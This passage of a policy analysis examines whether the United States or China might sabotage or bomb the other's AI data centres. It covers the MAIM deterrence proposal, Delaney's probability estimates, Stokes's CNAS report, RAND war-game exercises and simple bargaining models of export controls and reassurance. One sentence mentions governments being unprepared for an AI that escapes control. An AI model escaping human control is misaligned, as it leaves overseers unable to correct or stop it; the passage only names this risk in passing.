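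There is little evidence so far that Washington or Beijing sees the other's AI progress as grounds for a preventive strike. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Mazarr observes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports on Chinese officials suggest that they expect a gradual competition, in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model.

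The steps in MAIM begin with espionage to learn what the rival is doing, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and then physical attacks on data centres. In the worst case, states could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. To keep the arrangement stable, they want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities, and separate ordinary AI services from the projects that would justify sabotage.

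### The separate role of chip controls

Export controls belong to a different part of the strategy, which deals with rogue actors. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to license and track advanced chips somewhat as they track nuclear material, largely to keep terrorists and rogue states from gathering enough compute to do serious harm. They also want more chip factories in the United States, in case China attacks Taiwan.

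They therefore do not present force as the next step if export controls on China fail. MAIM applies even to a country with unlimited chips, and the United States is the most obvious target. They do, however, expect some leaders to consider bombing data centres if cyberattacks fail.

In practice the controls could still make sabotage harder or easier. Controls that leak make it harder. Chinese developers rent chips in South-East Asia and buy smuggled ones, so a government that wanted to stop a Chinese project might find part of it in Malaysia, or scattered among sites it did not know about. The chip tracking that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend would make sabotage easier, because the government would know where the chips were. That gives a rival a reason to refuse tracking, even if it agrees that terrorists should not have the chips.

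### How likely the argument is to hold

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, splits the MAIM argument into three claims and estimates a probability for each. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He assumes that the United States leads and China is the saboteur, but says the same reasoning applies to other pairs of rivals. Russia might have more reason to sabotage than China, since it cannot otherwise compete.

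His first claim, which he gives a 70 percent chance, is that China will expect to be almost powerless if the United States alone develops superintelligence, either because its government would fall or because it would no longer count as a great power. If that is true, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three claims are true.

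The same figures imply a 42 percent chance of attacks that cause such a delay, and a 17 percent chance that these attacks happen and the United States refuses to back down. So about three in five such attacks would bring a settlement, and the confrontation would continue after the rest. These numbers are one person's judgement, and the overall figure would fall to 15 percent if each of the three estimates were ten points lower, or rise to 39 percent if each were ten points higher. Burdette and Demelash, by contrast, judge a preventive attack over AI unlikely.

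The first claim depends on how much power superintelligence would bring. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* doubts that an AGI could leave an enemy defenceless. Cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, although Russia had strong reason to try in Ukraine, and an AGI could not reliably get into systems that are physically cut off from outside networks. Delaney raises a similar objection about nuclear weapons. An attempt to disable China's entire arsenal could mostly succeed and still leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. If the leading country expected this, it would be less able to dictate terms, and China would have less to fear.

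Export controls matter most to the second claim. Delaney thinks China will have little reason to attack if it expects to follow American advances quickly, for instance by stealing models. But he adds that a shortage of compute might keep China uncompetitive even with the same models. The better the chip controls work, the less China can count on catching up, and the stronger its reason to sabotage. Released Chinese models currently trail American ones by a few months, which suggests a weaker motive, since a country that close behind can still hope to catch up.

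### Seeing a rival's progress

MAIM requires each side to notice when the other is close to superintelligence. Delaney thinks China would probably notice, because it watches American AI closely and American companies can't keep its spies out. He also expects the final acceleration to take months or years, which leaves time to respond. But many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might know exactly what American laboratories are building and still miss its importance.

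Large data centres are easy to see, but a satellite could not show whether the chips inside were training a dangerous model or recommending videos. According to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, a single training run could soon need up to a gigawatt of electricity, enough for a city, but an important run may be smaller. The run of 10^26 operations described earlier would take about 32,000 H100 chips. If each chip needed about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the run would use 48 megawatts, about a twentieth of a gigawatt.

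The superpowers faced a version of this problem in 1963 while negotiating a nuclear test ban, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on that dispute for AI. Underground explosions could look like earthquakes, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. That summer they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which both could detect from a distance, but not underground. An agreement on AI might likewise cover only what outsiders can measure, such as the number of chips at a site, and leave out what worries them most.

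### Where the red line would be

An AI project has no red line as clear as a nuclear missile launch. The usual candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, but this can begin gradually and in part. Delaney points out that the United States could add chips and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that China never saw a step big enough to justify an attack.

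He replies that a threat can work without a clear line. Russia, for example, does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably behave more boldly if it knew that nobody would fire. He adds that a state could show its limit by starting with a small cyberattack and leaving time to negotiate before escalating.

The air-defence comparison makes MAIM look slightly better than it is. Both sides can see an aircraft and agree on whose airspace it is in, but the two governments might disagree about whether a data centre was doing anything dangerous. Starting small works better as a signal, but covert sabotage signals poorly because the victim may blame an ordinary fault. Sabotage open enough for the victim to understand also invites retaliation.

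Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, with no single moment at which one country gains complete dominance. Biology and strategic decisions, for example, are too complicated for raw intelligence to master quickly, and new discoveries still need to be tested and manufactured. If he is right, no country would have a good moment to attack or any need to. He admits that leaders might believe otherwise and start a war because of that belief. He also thinks leaders' views could change if a single decisive threshold did appear.

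### Whether the damage would last

To succeed, sabotage has to stop a project or delay it long enough for something else to change. Iran replaced the centrifuges it lost to Stuxnet within months. Destroying a data centre would destroy its chips but not necessarily the model, because developers save their progress during training and can store copies of a trained model's weights elsewhere. Once a country had superintelligence, a strike would mostly reduce the number of copies the country could run.

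An American company that lost chips in an attack could order more, though it might have to wait behind other customers. A Chinese company would have to replace them with weaker Chinese chips or expensive smuggled ones. Export controls would therefore make the damage last longer in China than in the United States, unless TSMC's factories had also stopped working.

Iran showed how exposed data centres can be when its drones struck Amazon sites in the Gulf on 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began their second war against it. Amazon reported direct hits on two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damage to a third, in Bahrain, from a drone that landed nearby. The attacks damaged buildings and cut off power, and the water used to fight the fires damaged more equipment. Two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati cloud region stopped working normally, and banks and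 payment companies lost services. Amazon warned that the physical damage would make recovery slow, and told customers to move their work to other regions.

The episode supports the claim that data centres are vulnerable, since a few drones put large commercial sites out of action. It is weaker support for MAIM, because Iran was already at war, was not trying to stop an AI project, and had the Gulf sites within easy reach of its drones. Companies with copies of their data elsewhere could also resume work much sooner than Amazon could repair its buildings. A training run is harder to move, because it needs tens of thousands of connected chips, but its developer could restart from a saved copy if it had enough chips elsewhere.

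Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Delaney replies that AI compute is still concentrated in a fairly small number of places and is easy to damage. Both can be right, since attackers could cripple the largest sites and still leave enough chips in smaller ones for a project to continue. Whether strikes could stop a dangerous project depends on how much compute it needs. The target list would be very long if 50,000 chips were enough, but short if it took a million.

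Governments and companies could also move their chips underground or spread one training run across several distant sites. Delaney thinks this would be slow and expensive, and a country that did it might lose some of its lead. The threat of sabotage could therefore slow AI without any attack, though it could also make a programme much harder to find and inspect, as happened in Iraq after 1981. Delaney also mentions that China might merely claim to have tampered with an American model. Officials who could not disprove the claim might hesitate to use the model for military work, and a decisive advantage would have to come from that work.

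### Whether the attacks would escalate

Delaney lists possible attacks, from cyberattacks to nuclear detonations, and expects each to be much less likely than the milder one before it. States routinely use cyberattacks against each other, but nobody has bombed the civilian data centres of a nuclear power. He thinks Chinese leaders would have to rethink their whole foreign policy to do so. He answers his own objection by noting that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in the 1930s.

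An attack on AI data centres is hard to keep limited when the same buildings serve the economy and the armed forces. The retired US general David Deptula argued in an article reported by Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon will need data infrastructure to connect its aircraft, missile defences, drones and space systems. If he is right, the Pentagon might interpret an attack on a data centre as an attempt to blind it before a war. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that data centres have become more valuable targets as federal agencies and infrastructure operators depend on AI for daily decisions and emergencies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want data centres in remote places partly to reduce this risk, but distance from cities protects only the people who would otherwise live nearby.

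In Powell's version of the bargaining model, the more the fighting would destroy, the larger a power shift has to be to justify an attack. If sabotage would destroy 5 percent of everything in dispute when it stays limited, and 80 percent when it leads to a major war, then the size of the shift needed to justify it depends mostly on the chance of war.

| Chance that sabotage leads to war | Expected share destroyed | Shift needed to justify sabotage |
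|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5 points |
| 10% | 12.5% | 14 points |
| 30% | 27.5% | 38 points |
| 60% | 50% | 100 points |

Sabotage looks attractive even against a small shift in power if it never leads to war, but no shift is large enough to justify it if the chance of war is 60 percent. The shifts needed to justify it would in reality be larger than those in the table, because sabotage usually only delays the rival. A leader who feared losing power altogether might still accept a much greater risk of war than the model allows.

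A country can also make its threat to retaliate more or less frightening in advance, and Delaney's advice on this depends on what the reader wants. Someone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should build data centres in remote places and not give them the strongest protection against foreign spies, so that rivals can see what is happening and could sabotage them with cyberattacks instead of bombs. Someone who prefers the race should harden the data centres, promise severe retaliation, and find ways to convince China that the United States does not intend to crush it. Delaney does not choose between the two approaches. The better choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much one minds sharing the future with China's government.

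### Mutual restraint and riding it out

Mazarr thinks MAIM rests on a misunderstanding of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because each superpower could retaliate after any first strike, so neither gained by going first. MAIM would make first strikes part of normal policy. He and his colleagues predicted that each side would study the other's AI with near-paranoid intensity and could easily misread what it saw. They also argued that the threat would not deter states from pursuing superintelligence, because a state that reached it before being attacked could prevent later attacks, and so would have a reason to hurry.

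Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China first formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also wants better intelligence about AI abroad and enough investment at home to keep the United States from ever falling far behind. Most important, he wants society to be able to absorb shocks, through stronger cyber defences, dispersed AI infrastructure and practice at recovering from disasters. He expects the first serious harm from AI to come from individuals, small groups or malfunctioning systems, and attacking a rival's data centres would not help with any of these.

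Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for the promises alone to be enough. Resilience is more reliable because a country can build it without anyone else's consent, but it can also alarm the other side. A government that sees its rival burying and dispersing its chips may conclude that sabotage will soon be impossible and that it should act now. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972 partly because a country with a good defence might feel free to attack.

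Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They warn that countries could race recklessly if they believe the first to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could survive coming second. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it.

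With this approach, the United States would not need to know how close China was. It could prepare for several outcomes at once, and the preparations would be useful even if AGI took decades. The approach fails if the advantage of being first really is overwhelming, because the country that came second could not withstand it. The same objection applies to Mazarr, and MAIM's defenders could reasonably answer that a country should not stake its survival on gradual progress. But if decisive superiority came suddenly, a saboteur would also have very little time to notice it.

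### Stokes and intervention against China

Jacob Stokes, who wrote *Superpowers and AGI*, was a national security official in the Obama administration and now works on Asian security at CNAS. He assumes that AGI exists or is near, without predicting when it will arrive, and asks how it would change relations between the United States and China in four situations: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to build it, one has it alone, or both have it.

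Among his nine recommendations, Stokes says the United States should keep its resources and technology from helping China develop AI, track the inputs to AGI and the abilities of leading systems, and hold an exercise to test when and how it "might intervene to stop China from developing AGI". If China develops AGI first, he says, the United States should be ready to copy or steal the technology. He also recommends talks with China about AI, because he thinks the two countries will have to compete and cooperate at once.

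Most of the attention went to the forms intervention could take. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes's observation that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Stokes considers diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and bombing, including preventive strikes before China has AGI. He thinks cyber sabotage might not lead to large-scale retaliation. According to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, a French account of the report, he calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. At an online event in early September, he said the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should work out what intelligence they would need before taking such extreme measures.

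Stokes asked the government to prepare to decide whether to bomb China's data centres, but headlines made the proposal sound more definite. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) ("mad proposal") announced that the United States should bomb them. Preparation can be sensible even for an option that leaders expect to reject. American planners studied an attack on China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, and the study helped persuade them against it. But plans can also make an option seem normal, and a rival that learns of them has to take them seriously.

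Stokes comes closer than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to treating force as the next step after denial. He recommends both for the same purpose and against the same country, whereas MAIM and the chip controls in *Superintelligence Strategy* have mostly different targets. If denial worked completely, the government would never have to consider intervention. But he does not say that it should attack when export controls fail. He recommends that it start planning now, while the controls are in force, and the trigger he has in mind is a surprise breakthrough, perhaps in robotics, that China could make without catching up in chips.

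His own analysis also weakens the case for a strike. He argues that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because its owner might fail to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost. A country that fell behind would therefore have some time to respond after its rival built AGI. It could steal the technology, which would reduce the rival's advantage without destroying anything. Under the bargaining model, theft would also leave both sides with less reason to fight, provided it did not itself start a crisis.

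RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about AGI in which participants had to judge whether technical claims about the progress of a Chinese crash programme were true. They wanted the US government to be better able to assess such claims. Suppose analysts thought there was a 2 percent chance in a given year that China was about to build AGI. If their warning signs detected nine out of ten real breakthroughs and gave a false alarm in one out of ten other years, about 84 percent of warnings would be wrong. Stokes himself thinks the arrival of AGI might be neither sudden nor visible.

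### The criticism of Stokes

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called strikes on Chinese data centres "the height of recklessness". He objected that they would risk a war between two nuclear powers over how China might or might not later use the buildings. This is the usual moral objection to preventive war, and it is stronger here than it was for Iraq or Iran, because a large data centre has thousands of ordinary uses, while highly enriched uranium has few besides bombs and research reactors.

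A defender of Stokes could reply that the planning exercise might show leaders exactly this, and that a president who first considered the problem during a crisis would be more likely to choose recklessly. That is a good defence of the exercise, but it doesn't defend a strike, which is what Hartung criticised.

Chinese state media responded by comparing the idea of using force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism, according to WinFuture. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run newspaper Global Times, wrote that China should treat such an attack as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific region and against targets in the United States, 何 reports. He also called for a stronger nuclear arsenal, which he described as China's final card. He said he wanted to deter a war, not start one.

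Hu does not speak for the government, and a commentator can promise fierce retaliation without having to carry it out. His article is still a useful sign of how Chinese leaders might interpret a limited strike. Stokes's plan and Hu's reply appeared while American and Chinese officials were preparing for their first formal talks on AI safety, planned for mid-September. The two governments were trying to agree on how to manage AI risks, including AI-enabled cyberattacks, and cyberattacks are among the measures Stokes wants the United States to consider.

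## How likely an attack on an AI programme is

Stokes wants the US government to prepare for an attack it may never make, and under MAIM any leading country should expect sabotage. Burdette and Demelash, two RAND researchers, make the most detailed case that war is unlikely. They assumed that AI would keep advancing quickly towards AGI, asked how governments would react, and worked through three scenarios in which fear of a power shift might lead to an attack.

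*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* still concludes in its final version that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also concludes that a state trying to keep its monopoly on AGI is more likely to attack than a state trying to stop a rival from gaining one.

Burdette and three colleagues explained the low estimate in a second article, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), which RAND has summarised. Preventive war is one of the six. AI might also make leaders confident enough to start a war, make wars cheaper to fight, cause social upheaval that leaders try to deflect abroad, set off military accidents, or give leaders bad advice. Burdette and his colleagues think what has restrained leaders in the past would still restrain them. Most governments try to manage a crisis instead of escalating it, nuclear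 weapons discourage attacks, and human oversight gives people a chance to catch mistakes.

### Four variables

The AI newsletter Import AI quotes the framework that Burdette and Demelash used. The pressure to attack depends on:

- the power shift that leaders expect
- how well the available ways of preventing it would work
- what those ways would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, whether as a war or as excessive demands from a stronger rival.

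A simple formula shows how the four combine. It extends a model in Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States could reassure countries that fear its AI. In that model, a state can attack at a cost of c before its rival gains a decisive advantage. If it waits, it risks losing V, and p is the probability that the rival uses its advantage to inflict that loss. Patell and Guest assume that an attack always works. If it works only with probability s, the state gains by attacking when:

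p × s × V > c

V stands for the size of the power shift, s for how well an attack would work, c for its cost and p for how inevitable conflict seems.

Because p, s and V multiply, an attack can be a bad choice even when the rival looks threatening. Suppose a government thinks it would lose 60 percent of everything it values if its rival gained AGI and used it aggressively. If it sees a 50 percent chance of that and a 50 percent chance that an attack would prevent it, the attack is worth 15 percent of what it values. A war between nuclear powers could easily do more damage than that. If the government were nearly certain of both, the attack would be worth close to 60 percent.

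### Chip denial and the four variables

The chip controls are meant to reduce V for the United States by weakening or delaying China's AI. Their effect on the other variables is less favourable. They make chips harder to replace, so damage from a strike would last longer, which raises s, although smuggling and renting scatter the targets. They also reduce trade, which lowers c. Years of controls may persuade each government that the other is hostile, which raises p. But a weaker China could make fewer demands, so American leaders might think conflict less likely.

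The controls probably increase V for China, because a country that cannot buy chips has less chance of catching up. The table uses invented figures to show how the same policy could affect the two countries. V and c are percentages of what each government has at stake.

| Possible attacker | p | s | V | p × s × V | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, no controls | 0.4 | 0.4 | 50 | 8 | 20 |
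| United States, with controls | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 | 6.25 | 18 |
| China, no controls | 0.4 | 0.3 | 50 | 6 | 20 |
| China, with controls | 0.5 | 0.3 | 80 | 12 | 18 |

Neither country gains by attacking in any row, which fits the low estimate of war. With the controls, China's reason to attack doubles. The United States' reason falls by only about a fifth, because the controls halve the loss it fears but the other variables get worse.

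The last row assumes Chinese leaders believe that AI will decide which country is stronger. If they expect a gradual competition and put the loss at 30 instead of 80, an attack would be worth only 4.5, and the controls would have made it little more attractive.

### A monopoly that starts to slip

Suppose the United States is the first to build AGI and keeps China from building its own for several years, mainly by withholding chips. American leaders expect the monopoly to last, so the loss they fear is small, perhaps 20. If p is 0.5, s is 0.6 and c is 18, an attack is worth 6, which is less than c. Then intelligence agencies report that China has learned to make good enough chips and will have AGI within six months. The feared loss rises to 70. The president now thinks conflict is more likely and expects AGI-equipped forces to suffer fewer losses, so p rises to 0.6 and c falls to 15. The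 attack is now worth about 25, which is more than c, so the president orders it.

Burdette and Demelash think a monopolist is more likely to attack than a state trying to prevent a monopoly. This may be because the monopolist already has the advantage, so it knows what it would lose, and it may have better weapons. The other state would have to attack a rival that is ahead, over an advantage that nobody has seen yet.

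Denial adds to this danger by prolonging the monopoly and, as in Bas and Coe's model, by making the leader complacent. A president who had spent years calling the lead essential would find it hard to announce that the country could do without it.

The American nuclear monopoly is the nearest precedent, and it ended without an attack. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, although the CIA had thought 1953 the most likely date. Some Americans had called for a preventive war, but President Truman did not start one. The United States then had too few bombs to be sure of winning quickly, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. A country with AGI might have fewer such worries, so the precedent is only partly reassuring.

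Winning the race to AGI would not end the risk of war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts preventive war among several independent catastrophic risks of AI, and notes that such risks can arise at many stages, including long after someone has built AGI.

### What leaders would have to believe

According to the RAND study that Import AI quotes, a preventive attack is more likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military superiority. It is more likely still if they also expect change to be rapid and the first country to develop AGI to keep its advantage.

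James Fearon, who traced preventive war to the commitment problem, doubts that AGI would be decisive between nuclear powers. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that it would not provide a reliable way to destroy an enemy's nuclear arsenal in one strike or a perfect defence against retaliation. A threatened country could build decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and find other ways to deliver warheads, and the attacker could never rehearse against the real arsenal. Even a country with a far larger economy and better conventional forces could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups to make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or to run campaigns that break down trust in a society.

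Fearon's argument limits V in the formula. It is strong for the United States, Russia and China, but it does not apply to a country without nuclear weapons. It also does not rule out losses short of invasion. A government might keep its missiles and still fear that a much richer rival would take its markets, buy off its allies or turn its people against it.

Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe, so Fearon's argument is reassuring only if leaders accept it. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that a government might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

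Sarah Kreps expects the most dangerous period to come before AGI, when nobody is sure how far a rival has got. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer because it would shorten this period and give governments a shared understanding of the risks. Brundage thinks the danger comes from speed itself, since competitors under pressure neglect safety and security. If Kreps is right, slowing China would prolong the uncertainty, a drawback that supporters of the controls seldom consider. Brundage's argument supports the controls only if the United States uses its extra time to be more careful.

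Officials might also not take AGI seriously enough to fight over it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that policymakers will probably dismiss the threat as science fiction, since they have no concrete evidence or experience of it. This complacency could make a preventive war less likely while leaving governments unprepared for an AI that escapes control. The prediction already looks less likely to hold in Washington, where BIS now refers to "super intelligence".

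Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, asks in *Import AI 430* (2025) whether it is better to tell policymakers how much powerful AI could change the world or mostly to avoid the subject. If believing that AI would give a decisive advantage makes leaders more likely to attack, then briefing them about it carries a risk. But keeping quiet works only until someone else briefs them, and they would then have to decide in a hurry. A briefing could also include Fearon's reasons for doubting that the advantage would be decisive.

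### What the exercises found

RAND has run a series of role-playing exercises, called Day After AGI, to learn how American officials might reason in a crisis. *Two Moonshots*, in which participants had to assess a Chinese crash programme, bears most directly on preventive attack. RAND reports that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could not have carried out without bypassing its usual procedures.

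This supports the claim that belief in a first-mover advantage makes people more likely to favour force, but it does not show that the belief comes first. Participants who already favoured a hard line on China may have been more inclined to believe in the advantage. The finding about procedures is more worrying, because those procedures give people a chance to ask whether the intelligence is right and what the consequences of a war would be.

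In another exercise, *Robot Insurgency*, players acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security, during a crisis caused by AI. They had to decide how to respond without knowing who was responsible. A government in that position could start an unplanned war by blaming a rival for an accident. According to RAND, the players prioritised faster analysis of AI and cyber incidents, stronger infrastructure and a detailed response plan written before a crisis.

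Role-playing exercises are good at exposing problems such as a missing plan or a term that participants understand differently. They cannot show how often a crisis would happen, because the organisers decide that there will be one. The players also know that nobody will die and that they will not have to defend their advice in public. A real president might be more cautious because the deaths and public scrutiny would be real, or more aggressive if advisers and voters demanded action.

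### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Mueller's essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues describes three ways a country with an advanced AI programme can avoid an attack, and each changes a different term in the formula. The country can harden, hide or duplicate its sites, which lowers s. It can threaten to retaliate, which raises c. It can reassure its rival, for instance by being open about its work or sharing technology, which lowers p.

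The threat of retaliation deters only an attacker that expects to be identified. The source of a bombing raid would be obvious, but the source of a cyberattack, an assassination or a faulty component might not be. Such threats therefore work worst against covert sabotage, the kind of attack that rivals are most likely to try. The "rideout" strategy that Frelinger and Mueller proposed in 2026 relies mainly on protection, which does not depend on knowing who the attacker is.

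Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two political scientists writing in the same collection, think traditional arms control would fail to provide reassurance because civilian and military AI are so similar and so closely mixed. Inspectors could check limits on military AI only by seeing a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable through watermarks, special hardware or safety rules. Companies might join to win government contracts, keep access to large markets and get help with the cost of compliance.

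Such a cartel could calm fears about ordinary data centres. It would do less to calm fears about secret projects, since a government hiding a programme would not label it. It would also need Chinese companies to join, and access to American chips would be an obvious reward for joining. Washington could offer that access only if it were willing to give up part of its lead.

### A promise not to use the advantage

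Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could reassure its rivals even if it gained a decisive advantage. Under a strategy they call restraint, it would commit not to use AI to threaten other countries' survival, or "trample" them, even though AI would make this easy. They argue that restraint would serve American interests, because a preventive war would be very damaging even if the United States won.

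An aggressive government has good reason to pretend to be restrained until it is strong enough. Spending money to show good intentions therefore proves little, since an aggressive government would spend it at least as willingly to avoid an early attack. To be persuasive, a government has to face a penalty for breaking its word. In Patell and Guest's main model, that penalty has to be at least as large as what an aggressive government would gain from domination. Damage to America's reputation would probably not be enough, and voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if their own country benefited. A financial penalty that seems huge today might also be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer.

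The government that made the promise may be replaced by one that breaks it, as happened with the Iran deal after a single election. In the model, a rival that expects an American advantage will attack if the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive is greater than the cost of attacking divided by the loss the rival fears (c ÷ V). Suppose the cost is a fifth of the feared loss, so the limit is 20 percent, and each presidential election has a 10 percent chance of bringing in an aggressive government. The risk is then 19 percent after two elections and 27 percent after three.

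Export controls make it harder for a rival to trust an American promise of restraint. Patell and Guest note that the rival needs to trust that promise only until the situation changes, for instance until it expects to catch up. If the controls delay that moment, the promise would have to be kept through more American elections.

Patell and Guest are more optimistic about avoiding an attack when the rival is unsure what will happen. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 60 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 percent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 60 percent chance that it would use it to trample China. The combined chance is about 22 percent, just above the 20 percent limit beyond which China would attack in this example. If American reassurance cut only the last figure, to 50 percent, the combined chance would fall to 18 percent and China would not attack.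 If the leaders were certain of the first two, reassurance would have to cut the last figure from 60 percent to 20 percent.

For the near future, Patell and Guest suggest several modest measures together:

- regular diplomacy and public pledges to respect other countries' sovereignty
- appointing officials with a record of restraint in the use of force
- adding respect for sovereignty to the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave
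- closer oversight by Congress of secret weapons programmes and first strikes.

An earlier bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. It might not apply to an AI-enabled first strike, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours. New rules for AI weapons could also backfire by suggesting that the United States was about to have them.

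Patell and Guest describe their stronger proposals as speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, so that it would lose them if it attacked. It could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or a switch that cuts power to military data centres if it strikes first. They compare the switch to the 2015 Iran deal, under which UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted otherwise. The sanctions did return in 2025, so an automatic penalty can work, but this one fell on the weaker side. A country with a decisive advantage could try to disable the switch or seize its chips. Placing chips beyond American control would also reverse the policy behind the export controls.

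### Where the two camps disagree

Patell and Guest place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) at the high end of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is, and Burdette and his colleagues at RAND at the low end. Part of the gap comes from what each group counts as conflict. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect sabotage, much of which could be covert, while Burdette and his colleagues judge war unlikely. A cyberattack that ruined a training run without leading to open fighting would fit both forecasts.

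The two camps agree that a government would be tempted to attack if it was convinced that a rival was about to gain decisive and lasting superiority. They disagree about whether governments will become convinced in time to act. MAIM depends on the assumption that they will. The low estimate of the chance of war makes sense if leaders stay unsure what AGI would do, trust their nuclear weapons to protect them, or learn of the threat too late.

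There is some evidence that foreign governments see American AI as a strategic threat. Patell and Guest cite research on how the Chinese military's researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. These military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. That view makes it easier to imagine Beijing seeing a private data centre as a military target, but it is a much weaker belief than thinking the data centre could make China's nuclear weapons useless.
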